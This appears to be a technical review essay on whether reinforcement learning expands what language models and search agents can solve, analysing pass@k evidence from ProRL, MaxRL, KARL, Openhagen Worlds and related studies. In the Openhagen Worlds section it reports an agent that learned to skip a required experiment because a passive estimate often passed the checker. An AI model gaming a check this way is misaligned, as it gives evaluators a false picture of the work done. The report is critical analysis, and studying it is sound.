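Supporters of reinforcement learning reply that most such tests cover training that was too short and too narrow. Their main example is ProRL, a training method published by Mingjie Liu and colleagues in 2025. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they trained for many more steps on a broad mix of tasks. ProRL adds a KL penalty to GRPO and periodically resets the reference policy, which lets the model drift further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. Liu and colleagues argued that the trained model can solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling.

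*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim problem by problem, with up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other tasks. Four of ProRL's developers were on the team. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once. The ProRL results are for its second release.

| Tasks | Both models | Only ProRL | Only the starting model | Neither |
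|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

An unchanged model sampled twice would also gain and lose a few problems, but in roughly equal numbers, so chance is a very poor explanation for 62 losses and nine gains.

The raw counts understate the gains because the starting model failed only 136 mathematics problems. ProRL solved 7% of those and failed 4% of the problems the starting model had solved. On the other tasks, the corresponding figures were 6% and 10%. Net coverage fell in both groups, but ProRL solved some problems that the starting model had failed.

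Logic puzzles were the most promising cases for new capabilities. On three puzzle types, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the first ProRL release kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a harder set of graph-colouring problems, it succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Wu and colleagues also found that the starting model often wrote correct puzzle answers in a form that the checker rejected, while ProRL had learned the expected form by training on these puzzle types. They corrected for this, but earlier evaluations had not, so ProRL's original scores may have overstated its gain in reasoning.

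More training steps eventually stop helping. *BroRL* (2025) reports that continuing ProRL gave a mathematics score of 62.1 after 225 further steps and 62.0 after 535. Drawing 512 answers per problem instead of 16 produced higher scores in less time. One likely reason is that if the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including a correct one, while a batch of 512 has a 40% chance. However, these scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the larger batches added new capabilities.

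*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a stronger positive result on a family of puzzles. The 4-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it reliably solved all of them. This meets the budget-based definition of a new capability. The mathematics benchmarks have produced no comparable result, perhaps because pretraining already covers school and competition mathematics so well.

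### An objective that favours hard problems

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that coverage falls partly because of what standard training maximises. If a model solves a problem with probability p, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p. The paper's method, MaxRL, approximates the average of log p, which it expands as

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

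If p is the chance that one attempt solves a problem, then log p = −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, summed over k ≥ 1, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximising log p therefore optimises pass@k for every k at once, with less weight on larger k, while ordinary training optimises only pass@1. With N sampled answers per problem, a simple estimator captures the first N terms of the sum.

The choice of objective changes how much each problem counts. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a problem with a success rate of 2% gets 15 times the weight of one at 30%. If the series for log p is truncated at 16 terms, the ratio is about 4, not far above GRPO's 3.3. The objectives differ more on easy problems. GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a problem the model solves 98% of the time counts as much as one it solves 2% of the time. Under log p, the easier problem gets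 about a fiftieth of the harder one's weight.

The estimator averages the gradient over only the successful answers. On fresh samples, this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with each problem weighted equally, no matter how many of its answers pass. Dividing by the number of successes supplies the factor 1/Z(s) that the usual weighted loss omits. The version used in the experiments also subtracts a baseline, so unlike plain imitation, it lowers the probability of wrong answers.

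The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, MaxRL had higher coverage than both the base model and GRPO. For the larger model, they also drew 4,096 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. The base model and the GRPO-trained model each solved 23, while the MaxRL-trained model solved 27, including all 23 that the base model had solved and three that neither of the other models solved.

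These three problems are the best candidates for new capabilities in competition mathematics, but the only evidence is 15 correct answers out of 12,288. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would produce about 12. Models don't guess uniformly, and the base model got none right, but someone would still have to read the 15 solutions to rule out luck.

The paper's own check found that the 15 solutions had much higher perplexity under the base model than 15 of the base model's own wrong answers. But a model's own text usually has lower perplexity under that model than another model's text does. A fairer test would compare the 15 solutions with MaxRL's solutions to problems that the base model can also solve.

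Even if all 15 solutions are sound, MaxRL may only have sharpened an ability that the base model uses too rarely for the test to detect. MaxRL averaged five correct answers per problem, a success rate of about 0.12%. The base model had no successes in 4,096 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.07% on any one problem. A second large sample from the base model would show whether the three problems were out of its reach.

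### What the base model already had

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They then drew 64 answers to each problem from the original model. It solved 60% of the problems within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

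This result shows how misleading "newly solved" can be when the earlier test was a single attempt. But the experiment is a lenient test of new capabilities. Du and colleagues chose problems on which the model's most likely answer was wrong, and the model already solved them in 23.5% of samples. A stricter test of the sharpening view would have used problems harder than GSM8K's that the model had also failed to solve by sampling.

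Du and colleagues also examined a related model's internal activity during training, using a sparse autoencoder to split it into features that people can interpret. The features that increased most were related to formatting, such as line breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. Adding those features to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy with formatting ignored changed much less, so much of the early gain came from writing answers where the grader could find them.

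Longer training also raised accuracy with formatting ignored, from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues call this a modest but real gain in reasoning. They did not measure whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts, so the gain may still be sharpening.

The token-replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes it harder to use coverage as a measure of what a model learned from training. With 256 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. A hybrid, in which the trained model's choices replace the base model's at about 4% of token positions, solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is probably real, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points. The interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero.

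Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer gave only 61.5%, so the benefit depends on combining the models within a solution. Training seems to have taught the model useful decisions but also narrowed its answers, and its own coverage curve shows only the net effect. About three quarters of the replacements in otherwise unsolved problems were ordinary changes of wording. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checks, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had learned where a check was useful, which a simple rule could not reproduce. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this proves training created solutions unavailable to the base model.

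### What pass@k can and cannot establish

If a model fails n times in a row, the largest success rate compatible with this at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the base model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 4.6%. If it fails all 1,024 attempts, the limit is 0.3%. A problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts on average will go unsolved in 64 attempts more than half the time.

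The same limit can hide a real improvement. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, and the team cancelled a longer training run. But even if training had raised the success rate on each of those ten from 0.01% to 0.1%, the trained model would still have had about a 50% chance of failing all 640 attempts at them. The team acknowledges that 30 problems are too few for a tight confidence interval and that it did not test ProRL's recipe.

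A benchmark of 30 problems is also too small for fine comparisons. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and a score near two thirds has a standard error of almost nine points if the problems are treated as a sample from a larger population. More attempts per problem do not reduce this error. Scores also vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues saw the same base model's single-attempt accuracy on 120 problems range from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

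When answers are short, a model can guess them given enough attempts, which limits how large a sampling budget is useful. Uniform random guessing would find a given AIME answer 6% of the time in 64 attempts, 64% of the time in 1,024 and almost always in 8,192. Some of the base model's coverage at the largest budgets may therefore be luck, which would make training look less effective than it is. Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests avoid most of this problem.

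Models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of compute. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so the base model could have made twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens. ProRL instead shortened answers from 10,422 tokens to 6,479.

A solution that appears once in thousands of attempts is useful only to somebody who can recognise it. Drawing 4,096 answers of 3,248 tokens each takes about 13 million tokens for one problem. That may be worthwhile with an automatic checker, but without one the correct answer is hard to identify among thousands of wrong ones. Yue and colleagues concede that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, but defend their budgets of 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic. Calling a problem "solvable" by the base model therefore means little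 without the number of attempts.

### From policy gradients to weighted imitation

The findings about base models also apply to reward-weighted imitation, because they don't depend on how the model is later trained. If the base model solves all 29 of Du and colleagues' problems within 64 attempts, a rejection-sampling run that draws 64 answers per problem will usually produce a correct answer to nearly every one.

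*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a formal argument that no method of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. A model can still make progress on an unsolved problem if training on easier ones succeeds, as the string experiment showed for policy gradients.

Findings about lost coverage carry over less reliably. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every correct answer, so in the two-problem example the base model would supply 15 solutions to the easy problem for each solution to the hard one. With the trained model's success rates, the next round would supply 1,800. Limiting the number of solutions per problem would prevent most of this imbalance, and MaxRL's division by the number of successes has a similar effect. The results from MaxRL and from the Lean runs closest to the forward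 KL suggest that a model can learn from its own successes and keep its coverage. However, both methods used fresh samples and penalised failures, and plain imitation lost entropy quickly in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

Wu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a policy-gradient method, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same problems. With 256 attempts, supervised training kept or raised coverage on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2% of problems, the supervised model 66.9% and the DAPO model 55.2%. With one attempt, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0%. But the supervised model learned from solutions supplied with the dataset, so its training resembles distillation more than imitation of the model's own answers.

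Positive results from policy gradients are the hardest to apply to reward-weighted imitation. Models trained with ProRL and MaxRL solved a few extra problems, but this is weak evidence that imitating a fixed batch would solve them too. Xiong and colleagues found similar average accuracy for the two kinds of training, but average accuracy doesn't show which problems became solvable.

### Widening coverage before reinforcement learning

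If training mostly makes existing successes more frequent, a better starting model should allow larger gains. Suppose a model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts. A batch of 16 answers would contain a correct one only 1.6% of the time. If earlier training raised the success rate to 5%, 56% of batches would contain a correct answer for reinforcement learning or weighted imitation to use.

TailSFT, a method from August 2026, widens the starting model's coverage before reinforcement learning begins. Evaluating it requires comparing the final model with the widened one to see what reinforcement learning added, and the widened model with the original to see what TailSFT added. The second comparison depends on where the supervised examples came from. Solutions from a stronger model or a person can introduce methods the original model would almost never produce, while training on the model's own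 rare solutions can only make them more frequent or help it with other problems.

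## Tool-using agents and discovery tasks

An agent that can search documents or run experiments receives new information, whereas a model that only samples more answers to a mathematics problem does not. The information the agent receives depends on which searches and experiments it chooses, so a small change in its early choices could determine whether it finds the facts it needs.

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director, so it must first search for the director's name. It makes a useful first search in 1% of attempts, follows that with the right second search 10% of the time, and then gives the right answer half of the time, so it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. If training on other questions raises the rate of useful first searches from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else, the agent succeeds once in 40 attempts. The chance that a batch of 64 attempts contains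 a success rises from 3% to 80%, so the next round of training usually has an example of the right second search to reward.

The theorem about support still holds. The probability of a whole run τ is

$$\mu(\tau)=\prod_t \mu(a_t|h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}|h_t,a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the agent's action and $o_{t+1}$ what the environment returns. Training changes only the agent's factors. The environment's factors cancel when we compare the new policy with the reference, so an exact update still only reweights runs that the reference could produce. But those runs can contain facts that the model could never have written from memory.

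Tools and training can separately improve an agent's performance. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found that, with up to 256 attempts, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools solved problems that a text-only model missed. The two models differed in both tools and training. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that agents working with images often did about as well with their tools disabled. A comparison isolates the effect of training only if both models have the same tools.

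### Counting attempts and rounds of interaction

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave both models the same search tool and introduced PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run allows at most T rounds of interaction. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

Zhai and colleagues define a policy's capability boundary at depth T as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training achieves capability expansion if the trained policy's boundary includes a problem that the base policy's boundary doesn't. It achieves efficiency improvement on a problem if both policies can solve it and the trained one does so more often in a single attempt. Taken literally, the definition of expansion is almost impossible to satisfy, because a language model already gives every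 answer a nonzero probability. In practice, they counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded, which is a fairly small budget.

They used three sets of 100 test problems. The first was mathematics without tools, as a control. The other two came from HotPotQA, where each question draws on two paragraphs. Comparison questions need two independent searches, while bridge questions, like the one about the director, need a second search that depends on the first result. Each search returned one paragraph from a collection of ten. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 other HotPotQA questions, and separately fine-tuned it on one expert demonstration for each of those questions. The table gives the percentage of bridge questions each model solved within 64 attempts.

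| Searches allowed | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With five searches and a single attempt, the base model scored slightly higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning, 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four points at 64 attempts. This reverses the usual pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that need sequential searches.

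The counts are too small to support that conclusion. On bridge questions, the trained model gained five problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. It also gained five and lost one on comparison questions, so there is no sign that the gain was specific to sequential searching. Pooling the two sets gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of some change at this budget.

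The results by depth also count against the idea that training made longer interaction more useful. Going from one search to five raised both models' scores by ten points, so the trained model's lead stayed at four points. Many bridge questions also needed less chaining than intended, since the base model solved 67% of them with one search.

Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting. On the five newly solved bridge questions, the base model's first search usually found the right intermediate fact, but the model failed to use it in the next search. The trained model's first searches were nearly the same, but it copied the fact into the second. This looks like a rare success becoming more common, since the base model could have a success rate above 4% and still fail 64 times.

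The supervised model solved four fewer bridge questions than the base model, but it gained three and lost seven, so the difference could easily be chance. The gap between the supervised and reinforcement-learning models is less likely to be chance, because nine questions were solvable only by the reinforcement-learning model and one only by the supervised model. Zhai and colleagues attribute this gap to the learning signal, since both methods used the same 200 questions. But the supervised model trained on 200 scripted demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning used about 16,000 of the model's own attempts. Training on the scripts also narrowed the supervised model's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 after reinforcement learning. The study didn't test reward-weighted imitation, which it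 could have done by fine-tuning on the several thousand successes among those 16,000 attempts.

### Recovering from mistakes

Larger sampling budgets give stronger evidence that agents differ from mathematics models. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 attempts per task, and the trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as attempts increased. The lead depended on how many turns each attempt allowed. The table shows success within eight attempts for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after GRPO, at a quarter of the full turn limit and at the full limit.

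| Task | Full limit (turns) | Quarter of limit, base (%) | Quarter, trained (%) | Full limit, base (%) | Full, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 70 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming with test feedback) | 10 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 24 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 10 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

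Zhu and colleagues then put both agents in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained agent chose better in only 43% of FrozenLake situations and 47% of programming ones. When the researchers first introduced a mistake, the trained agent chose better about two thirds of the time. Starting from a damaged program, it succeeded in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for the base model. So the trained agents mostly gained by repairing mistakes, which takes extra turns.

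They also offer an explanation for how training can extend what an agent solves without improving each step. On a set of command-line tasks, the trained agent's individual actions were almost as probable under the base model as the base model's own. But a complete successful run was far more probable under the trained agent than under the base model, with a log ratio of about 228 nats. This overstates the contrast, because the whole-run figure includes the agent's written reasoning and the single-action figure doesn't. Exact filtering would move the policy only 6.9 nats on a task that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, so most of the 228 nats probably reflect changes in wording and style. The base model may also have many other ways to succeed.

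### KARL and the exponential target

The agents described so far learned by policy gradient. *KARL* (2026), a Databricks paper, used a method much closer to weighted imitation. It trained GLM 4.5 Air, a large open-weight model, to answer questions by searching document collections. Training took at most three rounds. In each round, the current model generated a large fixed set of attempts, and training then fitted the next model to them.

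The training objective starts from the same KL-constrained problem as reward-weighted imitation, so the ideal policy is again μ·exp(r/β), normalised. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

KARL's method, OAPL, fits this equation directly instead of copying weighted samples. It estimates V* from a group of attempts at the same question and minimises the squared difference between the equation's two sides. For an agent, the log-probabilities cover only the words the model wrote, not the documents the search returned.

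Suppose one of eight attempts is correct and β = 0.5. The estimate of V* is 0.29, so the objective trains the policy to make the correct attempt 4.1 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.56 times as likely. Unlike filtered imitation, it therefore uses the failed attempts too. A perfect fit would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 51%.

In practice the method aims at a more cautious target. KARL uses one temperature to estimate V* and another for the strength of the KL term. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, work out what such a choice does. If ρ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, the solution satisfies

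$$\log\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

where A is the reward minus the estimate of V*, and τ makes the probabilities sum to one. With τ = 0 this is the exponential target. Implementations usually estimate V* at the higher temperature, which makes τ positive and limits how far the best answers rise. In the example, using the plain average reward in place of V* lowers the success rate after a perfect fit from 51% to 40%. Sakhi and colleagues also warn that weighted imitation, which keeps the exponential target, can quickly concentrate on the few samples it has seen.

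### Two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* argues that its training goes beyond sharpening. Its main evidence comes from TREC-Biogen, a set of 65 biomedical questions that each call for a written report. After three rounds of training, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen from the base model. The paper concludes that the trained model can solve some problems in two attempts that the base model could not solve in sixteen.

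That doesn't follow, because a report gets partial credit for each required fact it contains, and there are about seven per question. A model that learned to write more complete reports would raise its score on every question, even if the base model's searches had already found the same facts. The comparison of averages doesn't identify any question that the base model couldn't answer.

Solving more problems with two attempts after training than with sixteen before it would also be weak evidence of a new capability on a pass-or-fail test. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, at least one of two attempts would succeed 19% of the time, compared with 15% for sixteen attempts before training. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), which introduced OAPL, reports gains in pass@k for k from 1 to 256. Gains over that range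 make it less likely that training only concentrated the model on common answers, but they could still come from making rare solutions less rare.

*KARL* also reports results on questions left out of training. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent has to identify a single entity from many clues, the researchers sampled 16 attempts per question and trained only on questions that the model solved in some but not all of its attempts. After training, the model had at least one success on 37.2% of the questions it had never solved, and none of the questions it had always solved became unsolvable.

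This could be transfer between questions, which the exact update can't produce. However, the experiment lacked a control in which the base model got a second batch of attempts. If the base model solved each "unsolved" question 3% of the time, it would solve 39% of them at least once in a new batch of 16 attempts, without any training. Sixteen failures are compatible with success rates of up to 17%. The result shows that excluded questions can later be solved, but it doesn't show that the base model couldn't already solve them.

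When a BrowseComp-Plus run grows too long, the agent summarises its history and continues from the summary. A more revealing experiment separated searching from summarising by using one model to search and another to write the summaries.

| Searching model | Base model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Most of the gain came from better summaries, which affect every later search. This is good evidence that small improvements in what an agent carries forward can matter more than better searches. The base model's failures may also understate what it could find, because it often lost track of information it had already retrieved.

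*KARL* also tried imitation, training the base model on runs from two specialist versions of the agent. Combining several parallel attempts helped the resulting model on the training tasks but hardly at all on other tasks, while it helped the model trained with OAPL on both. The imitation data included runs regardless of their reward, so this experiment tested distillation and provides little evidence about reward weighting.

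### Expert iteration on discovery tasks

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) directly tests reward-weighted imitation on agents. It includes 27 families of computer-generated tasks in which an agent experiments on a hidden system and commits to an answer, which a program checks. In one family, the agent has to find one contaminated sample among 32 with five pooled tests.

Lorup trained Qwen3.8-27B with two rounds of expert iteration, using every decision in the model's successful attempts, and tested it on three task families not used in training, with 72 tasks in each.

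| Held-out family | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit coin (finding false coins with few weighings) | 24 | 46 |
| Mechanism discrimination (choosing between explanations) | 47 | 51 |
| Automaton learning (inferring a hidden machine's rules) | 14 | 14 |
| All three, as a share of 216 | 0.394 | 0.514 |

The overall gain was 0.120, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.194 if tasks are treated as independent. But 22 of the 26 additional successes came from the counterfeit coin family. Resampling whole families instead of tasks widens the interval to 0.000–0.306, so the evidence for a general improvement in experimental reasoning is weak. On the twelve related families that the model did train on, the gain was 0.019, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.052, although a method that taught a general skill would normally help there too.

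Imitation still seems to have produced a large improvement on the held-out counterfeit-coin family. The family has three levels of difficulty with 24 tasks each, so at least 22 of the 46 successes came from the two harder levels. In a smaller sample, the original model had solved only one of 16 tasks at those levels. It is unknown whether this was a new capability, because each model had one attempt per task and the original model might have solved the harder tasks with more attempts.

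Experiments with a 9-billion-parameter model fit sharpening better. After several rounds, its success rate on the twelve trained families rose from 0.090 to 0.148. It improved at least somewhat on all ten families in which it had succeeded at least once before training, including two held-out ones. It gained at most one success in each of the five families in which it had never succeeded. In rule induction, where the agent infers a hidden rule about triples of numbers, it came to solve three quarters of the introductory tasks in training but none at the harder levels used for testing. This run had also trained on some successful attempts by stronger models.

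Some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. The largest, in the contaminated-sample family of tasks, came mostly from writing actions in the required format. In another family, the agent was supposed to intervene on a system to measure a joint effect. It skipped the intervention in 5 of 23 tasks before training and in 19 of 24 afterwards, while its success rate hardly changed. An estimate from passive observation is sometimes close enough to pass the check, so imitating successful attempts also reinforces the shortcut. Lorup recommends keeping only successful attempts that also ran the relevant experiment.

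Lorup also trained the 9-billion-parameter model by online reinforcement learning on simulated laboratory work. Success on unseen tasks from the same family was already 0.221 before this training and rose to 0.721. This gain is far larger than the one from expert iteration, but the tasks were different and Lorup did not try imitation on them for comparison. On a broader laboratory benchmark, the model improved by finishing more answers in time and in the right format. Its accuracy on the questions it answered both before and after training stayed at about 64%.

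### A new mathematical result

AI systems can also find new results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The model could not have copied the proof from its training data, so a trained model, extensive search and human guidance can together produce new mathematics. To learn how much any one training method contributed, researchers would have to repeat the search with a model trained without it.
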